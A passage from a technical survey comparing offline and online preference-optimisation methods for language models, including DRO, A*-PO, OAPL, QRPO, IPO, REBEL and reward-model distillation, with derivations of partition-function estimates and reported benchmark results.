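DRO-V's lead over KTO is well outside the reported margins of about one percentage point, but it shrank by almost half with the larger model. DRO-V also had more information in this comparison. KTO needs binary labels, so Richemond and colleagues marked a response as approved if its score was above the batch average and as rejected otherwise. Part of DRO-V's lead may therefore come from using the full scores rather than from V.

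Tuning could also account for some of the gap. KTO did best at β = 5, the highest of the three values tried, so a higher value might have done better. DRO-V's default of 1 was the best of the same three values. The judging did not correct for length, and DRO-V's answer is longer in most of the eight examples the paper prints. When asked to label a book review as good or bad, the KTO model answered "Good Review", while the DRO-V model wrote a long paragraph that never gave either label.

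An ablation on the smaller model comes closer to isolating the effect of the per-prompt value. It varied whether the policy and value used separate networks or shared one, and whether each prompt had its own value or the whole batch had a single value. The figures are win rates against the starting model after 10,000 training steps, a quarter of the full run.

| | One value per batch | Separate values |
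|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| One shared network | 57.6% | 55.5% |

With separate networks for the policy and the value, learning a different value for each prompt added 4.5 percentage points over using a single value, and it won 54.9% of direct comparisons between the two. The per-prompt value therefore seems to matter, but a single value provides most of the improvement over the starting model. Sharing one network between the policy and the value worsened results far more than using a single value did. In the shared design, the policy's outputs also served as the value, so fitting one probably disturbed the other. Separate networks avoid this problem but require keeping a second network in memory, which removes part of DPO's advantage over PPO.

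These results come from small models of an old design, one dataset and one AI judge, and Richemond and colleagues acknowledge that the study is limited in tasks and scale. The experiments also don't test the case of one response per prompt. UltraFeedback has four responses to each instruction, and the training examples could share prompts, so the policy could learn from differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt even if V memorised every prompt.

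### Later comparisons with DRO

Later papers offer little independent support for DRO-V's lead. Matrenok and colleagues left DRO-V out of their experiments, noting that it had no open implementation and that training two networks jointly is more complex than fitting a policy alone. *ShiQ* (2025), a method for training on both single replies and longer conversations, uses a DRO baseline that has no value network and minimises a variance instead.

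One outside group has run DRO as a baseline on UltraFeedback. In *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025) report that their method, RPO, beats DRO, KTO and supervised fine-tuning. They argue that learning V jointly with the policy is unstable, but Richemond and colleagues' results on T5 show no sign of this. The win rate stayed between 76.8% and 79.1% when they changed the value network's learning rate by a factor of 50.

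RPO replaces V with an estimate from the dataset's responses to the same prompt:

Ẑ(x) = Σ_j π_ref(y_j|x) exp( r(x,y_j)/β ).

This would be correct if the sum ran over every possible response. A sum over four long responses is far too small, because the reference model gives each of them a tiny probability. The resulting targets require the policy to put all its probability on those four responses. If a prompt has only one response, the formula sets its target probability to 1 whatever its score. As written, RPO is largely a form of imitation, so its win over DRO is weak evidence about whether learning V works.

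### Sampling the constant for pass-or-fail rewards

If new responses can be scored automatically, a developer can estimate the constant without a value network by sampling responses from the reference model and scoring them. This works when scores come from unit tests, mathematics answer checks or reward models, but not when they come from logged thumbs-up labels, since no user is available to rate the new samples.

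The calculation is simplest when the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Let p be the reference model's pass rate on the prompt. A passing response contributes exp(1/β) to the average that defines Z, and a failing one contributes exp(0) = 1, so

Z(x) = 1 − p + p exp(1/β).

Estimating Z therefore means estimating a single proportion. This avoids the problem that makes some unbounded rewards require 10^40 samples, but estimation is still difficult when β is small and passes are rare. The table gives the constant β log Z and the chance that eight samples include no pass, in which case the estimate is zero.

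| Pass rate | Constant, β = 0.5 | Constant, β = 0.1 | Chance of no pass in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.955 | 0.989 | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.717 | 0.931 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 0.247 | 0.770 | 43% |
| 1% | 0.031 | 0.540 | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.003 | 0.314 | 99% |

With β at 0.5, missing the rare passes of a hard problem causes little error, because the true constant is close to zero. With β at 0.1, a 10% pass rate gives a constant of 0.770, but an estimate from eight samples will be zero 43% of the time. If one of the eight passes, the estimate is 0.792.

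Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, bound the error in the constant by the error in the pass rate multiplied by

β min( exp(1/β) − 1, 1/p ).

The first term in the minimum explains why a large β makes estimation easy. The second term suggests that a reasonable pass rate is enough for accurate estimation at any β, but it can fail as a bound when the samples contain no passes. With a pass rate of 10% and β = 0.1, it limits the error to 0.1, while the actual error is 0.770. The bound becomes reliable, up to a constant factor, once there are enough samples for the observed pass rate to be close to the true one.

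At small β, the typical error in the target log-ratio is about √((1 − p)/(pN)) for N samples and a pass rate of p. Eight samples give an error of 0.35 if the model passes half the time. Reducing the error to 0.3 takes about 100 samples at a 10% pass rate and 1,100 at 1%.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, average exp(r/β) in the same way for general rewards and use it to predict how much reward the optimal policy can gain. They prove that the estimate converges to the true gain, and they observed fast convergence on safety and summarisation tasks. But with n samples, the estimated KL divergence of the optimal policy from the reference model cannot exceed log n, which is 6.9 for 1,000 samples. As a rough rule, an accurate estimate therefore needs at least exp(KL) responses. For pass-or-fail rewards at small β, this is 1/p, where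 p is the reference model's pass rate on the prompt.

### Optimal advantage regression

Brantley and colleagues built a training method, A*-PO, on these estimates. It first samples several responses to each prompt from the reference model and computes the constant. It then trains on-policy, with one new response per prompt at each step, and minimises

( r(x,y) − V̂(x) − r̂(x,y) )².

This is DRO's loss with a fixed estimate V̂ in place of the value network. The method is named after the difference r − V, which is called the optimal advantage. Because V̂ is fixed, it cannot adjust to the policy and reduce the error that the policy learns from, as DRO's V can.

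The following results come from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on MATH, a set of competition problems. GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt and needs no value network. REBEL fits the difference in reward between two responses.

| Method | Accuracy on MATH500 | Training hours | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 74.4% | 20.5 | 0.133 |
| GRPO | 73.2% | 20.2 | 0.172 |
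| REBEL | 74.6% | 14.7 | 0.124 |
| A*-PO | 76.2% | 11.0 | 0.078 |

The clearest benefit is the time saved, which already accounts for the initial sampling. The accuracy lead is eight problems out of 500 and does not appear with smaller models. At 3 billion parameters, A*-PO scored 66.2% and REBEL 67.0%.

In these experiments, accuracy gained little from using more than eight samples per prompt. When Brantley and colleagues discarded problems on which all eight samples failed, training time fell by 28% and accuracy was the highest of the runs in that test.

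The results are weaker evidence for the formula than they seem, because A*-PO computes V̂ with β = 0.5 but trains with β = 0.001. For a problem with a 10% pass rate, the formula gives 0.247 at β = 0.5 and 0.998 at β = 0.001. The mismatch does little harm because training is on-policy. Brantley and colleagues prove, for a simple class of policies, that an error in V̂ does not change the average gradient in on-policy training.

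The best V̂ in this setting may be a good forecast of the trained model's accuracy. After training, the models solved about as many problems in one attempt as the reference model could in four to eight. With a moderate β, V̂ is higher than the reference model's pass rate, which allows for some of this improvement.

### Sampled values with off-policy data

*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) uses V̂ in a harder setting, where the training responses come from an older copy of the policy. This often happens in large training systems, where one set of machines generates text while another updates the weights. The paper's method, OAPL, uses the older copy as the reference model. It samples a group of responses to each prompt from this copy, computes V̂ from their rewards, and trains the current policy on the same responses with A*-PO's loss. After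 a set number of steps, it replaces the older copy with the current policy and discards the old data.

On three sets of competition mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with OAPL did better than one trained with GRPO, even though OAPL refreshed the older copy only every 50 steps and GRPO's data were at most one step old. For coding, Ritter and colleagues used OAPL to train a 14-billion-parameter model in two rounds, each on a fixed set of responses, with about 400 updates in the first. It matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which was trained with GRPO from the same starting model, and it needed about 200,000 generated responses instead of 650,000. They chose the best of four checkpoints by their scores on the test problems, which favours OAPL somewhat.

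This is stronger evidence than the T5 experiments provide that a squared-error fit with a per-prompt value can work on modern models with off-policy data. But OAPL still relies on several responses per prompt, and it uses different values of β for estimating the per-prompt value V̂ and for the loss. In the mathematics experiments, Ritter and colleagues tried 1 and 5 for the estimate and 0.01 and 0.001 for the loss. On a problem that the older copy solves half the time, V̂ is then 0.62 or 0.52, which is much closer to the average reward of 0.5 than to β log Z, which is above 0.99 with either β used in the loss. OAPL's success is therefore better evidence for subtracting some per-prompt value than for subtracting exactly β log Z.

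## Turning rewards into ranks so that the constant is known

DRO, A*-PO and OAPL take the rewards as given and learn or estimate a value for each prompt. Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), which Matrenok and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, changes the rewards instead. It replaces each score with the response's rank among the reference model's answers to the prompt. The per-prompt constant is then the same for every prompt and can be computed with a short formula.

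### Z as an average over rewards

The partition function looks intractable because it sums over every possible response. But responses with the same reward r all contribute the same factor, exp(r/β), so the sum can run over rewards instead:

Z(x) = Σ_r P_ref(r|x) exp( r/β ),

where P_ref(r|x) is the probability that a response from the reference model earns reward r. Statisticians call this average the moment generating function of the reward distribution, evaluated at 1/β. Many standard distributions have a simple formula for it. If a prompt's rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, for example, the constant β log Z is exactly μ + σ²/(2β).

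Matrenok and colleagues derived their figure of 10^40 samples from the sampling error for normal rewards. With a large number n of samples, the estimate of log Z has a standard deviation of about

√( ( exp(σ²/β²) − 1 )/n ).

Only the ratio of σ to β matters here. If the two are equal, reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 takes 172 samples. If σ is three times β, it takes about 810,000. The figure of 10^40 comes from a ratio of 10, where the exponential alone is about 10^43.

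The formula holds only when n is very large. With a handful of samples, the main problem is that the estimate is far too low. At a ratio of 10, the true constant is 5 (taking μ as zero), but an estimate from ten samples averages about 1.3, because the rewards that matter most lie about ten standard deviations above the mean. At this β, the original rewards also set a target that no real training run could reach, because the optimal policy would score about ten standard deviations above the reference model on average.

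### Ranks have a known distribution

QRPO's quantile reward, q(x,y), is the probability that a fresh response from the reference model scores no higher than y. A response that matches or beats 80% of the reference model's answers has a quantile reward of 0.8. If ties are rare, these rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, because 30% of the reference model's answers always fall in its bottom 30%, and likewise for any other percentage. The partition function is therefore

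Z = ∫₀¹ exp( t/β ) dt = β ( exp(1/β) − 1 ),

which does not depend on the prompt. The loss for one response is

L = ( q(x,y) − β log Z − r̂(x,y) )².

When β is 0.1, Z is about 2,203 and the constant is 0.770. The loss then sets these targets:

| Rank among the reference model's answers | Target implicit reward | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.230 | × 10 |
| 90th percentile | 0.130 | × 3.7 |
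| 77th percentile | 0 | × 1 |
| Median | −0.270 | × 0.067 |
| Worst | −0.770 | × 0.00045 |

Only answers above the 77th percentile become more likely, and the optimal policy draws 90% of its answers from that group. An answer's probability can increase by a factor of at most about 1/β. At a β of 0.03, this limit is 33, whereas UNA's target for a score of 0.9 is an increase by a factor of about 10¹³.

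A smaller β raises the threshold, to the 95th percentile at β = 0.01 and the 99th at β = 0.001. Most training responses should therefore become less likely when they come from the reference model, and Matrenok and colleagues saw this at every β they tried. They also trained on an offline preference dataset in which the preferred responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and the others 0.45. At β = 0.1, the preferred responses became more likely and the others less likely. At 0.01 and below, both kinds became less likely, as expected when both averages are below the threshold.

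### The algorithm

Most of the extra work comes before training. For each prompt, the developer samples n responses from the reference model and scores them with the reward function. The developer also records the reward and the reference log-probability of every training response. The estimated quantile of a training response is the share of the n reference rewards that are no higher than its own. Training then minimises the squared error with β log β + 1 as the constant. This constant omits the −1 in the formula for Z, which makes almost no difference at the usual values of β.

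Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt. They sampled them at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature gave less varied rewards and worse results in early experiments.

The estimated quantile has a standard deviation of √( q(1 − q)/n ). With ten reference responses, that is 0.16 for a median response and 0.095 for one at the 90th percentile. Unlike the estimate of log Z, the estimated quantile is correct on average, so a network trained on many prompts can average out some of the noise. But the target log-ratio is the target implicit reward divided by β, so an error of 0.16 shifts it by 1.6 at β = 0.1 and by 53 at β = 0.003.

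Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, leaves their ranks unchanged, so the arbitrary zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward model doesn't affect them. Ranking also puts every prompt on the same scale, so a given β has much the same effect for chat as for code.

However, only QRPO's loss is pointwise. Its label still depends on a comparison, because the quantile is the response's win rate against the reference model, with ties counted as wins. QRPO also requires scoring new responses, so it can't use logged thumbs-up labels.

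### A policy close to best-of-N sampling

A policy that is optimal for ranks is generally not optimal for the original rewards. Suppose the reference model's answers to one prompt score between 0.50 and 0.51, and its answers to another score between 0 and 1. When β is 0.1, QRPO makes the best answer to each prompt ten times as likely as it is under the reference model, even if the differences on the first prompt are only noise in the reward model. Answers that beat everything the reference model writes all get a quantile of 1, so their ranks do not distinguish between them. Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge that ranks become less informative as the policy improves, and suggest updating the reference model between rounds of training.

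The new optimum resembles best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. The chance that the best of N falls below quantile t is t^N, so best-of-N multiplies the probability of a response at quantile q by N q^(N−1). A KL-regularised objective with log q as its reward has exactly this solution, with N = 1/β + 1. QRPO uses q instead of log q, but the two policies are nearly the same near the top, where log q ≈ q − 1. At β = 0.1, N is 11. Best-of-11 multiplies the probability of the best answer by 11, and QRPO multiplies it by 10. At the 90th percentile, the factors are 3.8 and 3.7. The policies differ more in relative terms on weaker answers, with factors of 0.011 and 0.067 at the median.

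If rewards are normally distributed, the best of 11 answers averages about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, a much more realistic target than 10. QRPO in effect trains the model to reach roughly this quality in a single attempt.

Developers can also reshape the ranks. For any increasing function f of the quantile, the partition function is

Z = ∫₀¹ exp( f(t)/β ) dt,

which a computer can evaluate once for the whole dataset if it is finite. The inverse of the normal distribution function, for example, turns the even spread of ranks into a bell curve. This doesn't recover how far apart a prompt's original scores were, because every prompt gets the same curve. Matrenok and colleagues prove that a broad class of such functions leads to the same policy as β shrinks, once β is adjusted for the slope of f at the top. In preliminary experiments, log q did slightly worse than q.

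### Pass-or-fail rewards

Ties break the even spread. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the reference model passes with probability p, every failure ties with all the others and has a quantile of 1 − p. Every pass has a quantile of 1. The partition function becomes

Z(x) = (1 − p) exp( (1 − p)/β ) + p exp( 1/β ),

so it depends on the prompt again, and the developer has to estimate p. Matrenok and colleagues derive the general version for rewards with fewer than about ten possible values but leave testing it to future work.

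The change in the optimal policy is a bigger problem than the extra estimate. The gap between a pass and a failure is 1 in the original rewards but only p in the quantile rewards. The table shows how much more likely the optimal policy makes a passing solution at β = 0.1.

| Pass rate | Original reward | Quantile reward |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | × 1.11 | × 1.11 |
| 50% | × 2.0 | × 2.0 |
| 10% | × 10 | × 2.3 |
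| 1% | × 99.6 | × 1.10 |

So on hard problems, the quantile reward provides little training signal from the model's rare successes. Counting only strictly lower scores would largely fix this, because failures would get a quantile of 0 and passes would get 1 − p.

The share of LeetCode test cases passed can take many values, and Matrenok and colleagues treated it as continuous, but ties can still occur. If all 20 sampled solutions to a problem fail every test, each has a quantile of 1. With their selected β of 0.01, the loss would then train the model to make each failed solution about 100 times as likely.

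### Chat results with Llama and Mistral

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and Mistral 7B, both already able to follow instructions. For chat, they used prompts from UltraFeedback and Magpie-Air, a dataset of 98,000 training prompts with answers from a stronger Llama model. The reward model ArmoRM supplied the scores for QRPO and REBEL and most of the preference labels for DPO and SimPO.

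They trained 225 models per method. Four combinations of model and dataset, each with six data settings and nine combinations of β and learning rate, account for 216, and the coding task accounts for the other nine. The training responses were either taken from the dataset, the best and worst of six answers from the reference model, or two of those six chosen at random. In half of the settings, they first fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses. They chose each method's best model on validation prompts and tested it on different prompts, which is fairer than choosing it on the test prompts.

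The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model and dataset | Start | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Magpie-Air | 18.1 | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 18.1 | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral, Magpie-Air | 27.6 | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 27.2 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |

QRPO leads clearly only with Llama. With Mistral, it is 0.4 points ahead of SimPO on one dataset and level with DPO and SimPO on the other. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the reported error bars exclude variation between runs, so a lead of one or two points may not recur if training is repeated.

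An appendix gives each method's best result in each of the 24 combinations of model, dataset and data setting. DPO has a higher unadjusted ArmoRM reward than QRPO on the test prompts in 15 combinations and a lower one in 8, with one tie. After adjusting for length, DPO is higher in 13 and QRPO in 11. QRPO does best on the datasets' own responses, where its unadjusted reward is higher in 5 of 8 cases, while DPO's is higher in 12 of the 16 cases that use responses from the reference model. No QRPO run improved on its starting point with Mistral, UltraFeedback and random pairs. The headline results therefore show that QRPO can match or beat DPO with a well-chosen data source, but not that it is better on any given dataset.

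Matrenok and colleagues also left out KTO, because an earlier study had found it weaker than DPO and SimPO. Without DRO or KTO, the experiments don't show whether a known constant works better than a learned or shared one. They also trained every method on two responses per prompt, although QRPO's loss treats each response separately.

### How many reference responses are enough

The weaker results on the reference model's own answers may come partly from using too few reference responses. The main chat runs used one per prompt for Magpie-Air and three for UltraFeedback. Matrenok and colleagues varied this number in a separate test with Llama and Magpie-Air. The final reward kept rising with more reference responses when the training responses came from the reference model, but one or three were enough when they came from the dataset. The dataset's responses come from a stronger model and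 often score higher than everything the reference model produces, so extra comparisons rarely change their rank.

The better data source also depended on β. At β = 0.1, training on the reference model's answers worked better than training on the dataset once a modest number of reference responses were available. At β = 0.003, training on the dataset's responses gave the best results overall, and training on the reference model's answers came close only with many reference responses.

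### Training with a very small β

The best Llama model on Magpie-Air used a β of 0.0003 and a single reference response per prompt, so the estimated quantile is 1 if the training response wins or ties and 0 if it loses. The constant at this β is 0.9976. At the first step, the error is therefore 0.0024 for a winning response and −0.9976 for a losing one, and the loss pushes losing responses down about 400 times as hard as it pushes winning ones up. After fine-tuning on the preferred responses, this run learned almost entirely by making losing responses less likely.

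The exact formula for Z made little difference here. Subtracting the maximum reward of 1 instead would have set almost the same targets, except that the target for winning responses would have been their original probability. Losing responses had a target log-ratio of about −3,300, which would ruin the model if training reached it. Matrenok and colleagues report that small-β runs improve quickly and then deteriorate sharply. The selected checkpoint came from step 160 of 764.

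They attribute the early improvement to generalisation. Training lowers the probability of poor responses more than that of good ones, which leaves more probability for even better answers, but the loss doesn't control where that probability goes. They consider this acceptable for a narrow benchmark but too risky for a general-purpose model, for which they recommend several rounds at a larger β, each using the latest policy as the reference model.

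N rounds at β provably lead to the same optimal policy as one round at β/N if the rewards stay the same. But QRPO's rewards are ranks, which change when the reference model does. With ranks recomputed, two rounds at β = 0.1 make the best answer 10 × 10 = 100 times as likely, while one round at 0.05 makes it only 20 times as likely. Repeated rounds of QRPO therefore move the policy further than a single round at β/N.

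### LeetCode

Scores fit code more naturally. Matrenok and colleagues trained the Llama model on 2,641 LeetCode problems. They sampled 20 solutions to each problem and used all 20 to compute the ranks. For DPO and SimPO, they converted the same test results into ten preference pairs per problem. The figures are the average share of test cases passed on the test problems.

| Method | Test cases passed |
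|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.9% |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions | 18.8% |
| SimPO | 22.3% |
| REBEL | 26.1% |
| DPO | 30.2% |
| QRPO | 32.7% |

QRPO beat DPO by 2.5 points on a test set of only about 114 problems. On a validation set of the same size, DPO scored 31.7% and QRPO 31.6%. These results suggest that the two methods perform about equally well, although one might expect QRPO to have a larger advantage on a task where preference pairs discard so much of the score.

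### Length bias with scores and with preferences

Training on preferences tends to produce longer answers, partly because many judges prefer them. Matrenok and colleagues examined whether training on scores avoids this. For each trained model's answers to test prompts, they compared the implicit reward with the answer's length relative to the reference model's usual length for that prompt. For the Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, longer answers had higher implicit rewards under DPO and SimPO, but not under QRPO or REBEL. SimPO's answers were shorter than DPO's on average, but the link between length and implicit reward was just as strong.

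REBEL also trains on pairs, so the contrast is between numerical scores and binary preferences, not between single responses and pairs. ArmoRM was designed to resist length bias, and Matrenok and colleagues suggest that its scores retain this resistance but that converting them to preferences loses it. The shape of the losses could also explain the result, since QRPO and REBEL have finite targets while DPO and SimPO do not.

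A model can write long answers even when its implicit reward is only weakly linked to length. The Llama model trained with QRPO on UltraFeedback won 65.6% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons before the length adjustment and 49.8% after it, which suggests that its answers were long. The adjustment raised the win rates of the other three methods in this setting. Matrenok and colleagues also observed that ArmoRM still gives longer answers higher scores on text unlike its training data, and a method that follows ArmoRM's scores closely will pick up that bias.

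### QRPO in the Apertus models

The largest known use of QRPO is in training two open Swiss language models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on these models, describes training on about 380,000 ordinary prompts, with ten reference responses each and scores from a reward model. For about 73,000 further prompts on contested political and moral questions, an AI judge rated each answer from 1 to 9 on how well it followed a charter of Swiss constitutional values, then ranked the top five answers by direct comparison. QRPO can use these rankings directly because it needs only the order of the answers.

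In the developers' tests, QRPO and DPO performed about equally well on the 8-billion-parameter model, and QRPO did better on the larger one. The tests add evidence at a larger scale than the original experiments, but this evidence is not independent, since the Swiss AI Initiative supported both projects.

The test also provides little evidence about whether detailed scores help. For each ordinary prompt, the developers chose one response that scored above all ten reference responses and one that scored below their 20th percentile. The better response therefore always had a quantile of 1 and the other a quantile close to 0, so QRPO was learning from something close to approval and disapproval labels. The developers chose extreme responses because these had worked slightly better in early experiments.

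They also divided β by the length of the response, which improved both QRPO and DPO. A β of 5 became about 0.03 on average after the division. They made the same change in the formula for Z for consistency. But when β varies between responses to the same prompt, the target probabilities sum to one only if ranks are spread evenly among responses of each length. If longer responses tend to rank higher, the constant is no longer exact.

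*Apertus 1.5* (2026), a later report from the developers, describes tuning experiments with offline, length-normalised and online DPO. These experiments do not show that QRPO performed worse, and there are still few independent tests of QRPO.

### Other approaches from 2026

Later work still considers ways other than ranks to handle the constant. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) discusses replacing β log Z with the mean reward, a simpler option for online training. Quantile rewards have a mean of 0.5, so at β = 0.1 this method would aim to raise the probability of every answer above the median instead of only those above the 77th percentile.

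*Reward Alignment Optimization*, an offline method, keeps the reward model's scores and separates differences in reward from the unknown constants by using a relationship between the constants of prompts that share a beginning. A prompt followed by the first few words of an answer is itself a prompt with its own partition function Z, and Z for the shorter prompt is the average of Z over the reference model's possible continuations. The paper reports consistent gains over existing direct alignment methods on several base models.

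## Comparing scored responses to the same prompt

QRPO makes the constant known by giving up the original scale of the rewards. If a prompt has at least two scored responses, a developer can keep the scores and let the constant cancel, as it does in DPO. The simplest loss of this kind compares the gap between two scores with the gap between two implicit rewards:

L = ( [ r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ] − [ r̂(x,y₁) − r̂(x,y₂) ] )².

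In the two-response example, with rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 1, the gap between the implicit rewards is log( π(A|x)/π(B|x) ). The loss is zero when this gap equals 1, which gives A its optimal probability of e/(1 + e) = 0.731. Rewards of 10 and 9 lead to the same policy, whereas the uncorrected match gave A a probability of only 0.52 for those rewards.

Write e for the part of the gap that the policy has yet to match. The gradient is

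∇L = −2β e ( ∇log π(y₁|x) − ∇log π(y₂|x) ).

At the first step, e is the difference in scores, so a pair with scores of 0.9 and 0.3 gets six times the weight of a pair with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. This weight falls to zero once the difference in the policy's implicit rewards matches the difference in scores. DPO gives both pairs the same weight at its first step.

Matching reward gaps determines only the differences between responses' log-ratios. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give an example with three possible responses, only two of which appear in the data, where infinitely many policies minimise the loss. If those two have rewards of 1 and 0, the first must be 2.7 times as likely as the second, but the third can have a probability of 1% or 99%. If the data cover every response, only the optimal policy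 minimises the loss, because the probabilities must sum to one.

### IPO's fixed margin

IPO (identity preference optimisation), the method that Azar and colleagues propose, applies the squared loss to pairs without scores. It gives every pair the same target. With y₁ as the preferred response, the loss is proportional to

( r̂(x,y₁) − r̂(x,y₂) − ½ )².

The margin of ½ comes from IPO's choice of reward, which is the probability that a response beats a random response from the data. Suppose raters always prefer A to B and the data contain both equally often. If a response compared with itself counts as half a win, A wins three quarters of the time and B one quarter, so their rewards differ by ½. At β = 1, the optimal probability of A is 0.622.

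If only 73% of raters prefer A, the remaining pairs have targets of the opposite sign, so the average target falls to 0.23 and the probability of A to 0.56. The Bradley-Terry model would give 0.731 for the same votes, so IPO optimises a different quantity from DPO even with unlimited data.

Azar and colleagues chose a bounded reward because Bradley-Terry implies an infinite reward gap when every recorded vote favours A over B. The best DPO policy then gives B zero probability, however large β is. In their experiments, which used three or four possible responses and no language model, DPO converged to always choosing the top response at every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when β was large. But IPO's margin is the same for a narrow win and a wide one, so it limits overfitting without using information about how much better one response is.

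### REBEL's sequence of regressions

*REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses the actual difference in scores as the target and repeats the fit over multiple iterations. In each iteration, the current policy writes two responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and training fits the difference in implicit rewards to the difference in scores. The current policy serves as the reference model for that iteration, and the newly trained policy replaces it in the next. One response in each pair can instead come from a fixed dataset.

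If every fit is exact, each iteration multiplies the odds of A over B by the same factor. In the two-response example, the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.731, then 0.881, then 0.953. The policy therefore moves further from the original model with each iteration, even though β stays the same.

Exact fits are unrealistic, and Gao and colleagues prove a bound that does not require them. Suppose the average squared error on the training distribution is at most ε in each of T iterations. With a suitable β, at least one of the resulting policies then earns an average reward that falls short of any comparison policy's by at most about

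√(1/T) + √(Cε),

up to constant factors. Here C is the largest ratio between the comparison policy's probability for a response and the probability under the distribution that supplied the second response of each pair. If the comparison policy makes no response more than ten times as likely, C is at most 10 and a small ε is enough. If it often writes answers that the data almost never contain, C is enormous and the bound says little.

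The first experiments trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared 600 summaries from each model with human-written ones. The table gives the percentage of these comparisons that the model won, averaged over three training runs where available.

| Method | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.9 | 28.2 | 45.2 |
| DPO on a fixed preference dataset | 42.7 | 53.7 | 68.4 |
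| DPO on fresh responses | 47.2 | 63.1 | – |
| PPO | 51.7 | 67.4 | 77.6 |
| REBEL | 55.1 | 70.2 | 78.1 |

The most informative comparison is with DPO on fresh responses, because Gao and colleagues changed only the loss and reduced each score difference to a binary label. REBEL leads by 7 to 8 points when GPT-4 is the judge. But at 2.8 billion parameters, the two methods' summaries have almost the same average reward-model score (2.44 and 2.37), so much of REBEL's lead may come from qualities that the reward model did not measure. The 6.9B figure for PPO comes from another paper, so REBEL's half-point lead over it means little.

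A second experiment comes closer to offline training. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model wrote five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, ArmoRM scored them, and the model was then trained on the best and worst of the five, once with REBEL and once with DPO. REBEL reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.3% on AlpacaEval 2, against 44.9% for DPO and 22.9% for the starting model. Without the length adjustment, REBEL scored 41.8% and DPO 41.6%. Two further iterations of REBEL raised the length-controlled rate to about 50%, but its score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, fell from 34.5 to 30.0. Gao and colleagues suspect the model overfit the prompts.

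REBEL's advantage here seems to come from shorter answers of similar quality, which fits Matrenok and colleagues' finding that its implicit reward is less strongly linked to length. The advantage is also inconsistent, since REBEL trailed DPO in three of their four chat settings.

### Distilling one or several reward models

REBEL assumes a reward function is available. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) train a reward model on ordinary preference pairs and use its scores as targets for the same squared loss. The whole process is offline, and the reward model needs to score each response only once.

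Training on the pairs directly would avoid the need for a reward model, but it has no finite target. If each response appears in only one pair, a sufficiently flexible policy minimises the DPO loss by giving the rejected responses zero probability. The preferred responses need only a nonzero probability, so nearly all of the probability can go to text outside the dataset. A reward model assigns finite scores, and a developer can regularise it before using its scores to train the policy. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the data cover every response, matching the reward model's score differences gives the optimal policy for that model.

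The reward model may itself be wrong, so they extend the method to several. For each reward model rᵢ, they measure the policy's gain over the reference model:

E_π[ rᵢ ] − E_ref[ rᵢ ] − β KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

They then look for the policy with the largest worst-case gain across the reward models. Subtracting the reference model's average reward removes any constant offset between the reward models.

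According to their theorem, the solution is whichever reward model's optimal policy is closest to the reference. This holds if the set of reward models contains every weighted average of its members, but the theorem omits that condition, and without it the result can fail. Suppose one model gives A and B rewards of 1 and 0, another gives them 0 and 1, and β is 1. The first model's optimal policy gains 0.12 under its own reward but loses 0.34 under the other. Keeping the reference model unchanged gains 0 under both, so it has the better worst case.

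The training loss is simpler than the theory. On each batch, it uses the reward model that the policy's implicit rewards fit best, and adds a small penalty on KL( π_ref ‖ π ). At the first step, all implicit rewards are zero, so the best fit is the most cautious reward model, the one with the smallest score gaps.

To test this, Fisch and colleagues trained PaLM 2 models, again on Reddit summaries, using preferences they had deliberately biased by length. They first relabelled the data with a reward model used as ground truth, which labelled the longer summary as better in 61% of pairs. They then built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary was preferred between 20% and 80% of the time. For the version with several reward models, they trained five on subsets with different length biases.

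When longer summaries won half the time or less, every version that used distillation earned a significantly higher reward from the judge than DPO or IPO. The five-model version was generally the best. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model worked best. DPO with the KL penalty but without distillation did no better than the distillation methods, so most of the improvement seems to come from the squared loss on score differences.

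The researchers knew that length was the problem and varied it across the five reward models, an advantage few developers would have. An ensemble made from different checkpoints of one reward model brought no gain. The judge and the trained reward models also shared a base model, which may have made the judge's scores easier to imitate.

On Anthropic's helpfulness data with no added bias, the differences were small. A Gemini model preferred the five-model version to the starting model in 65.8% of comparisons, the single-model version in 65.6% and DPO in 64.2%. When compared directly, the single-model version and DPO each won 48.2% of comparisons.

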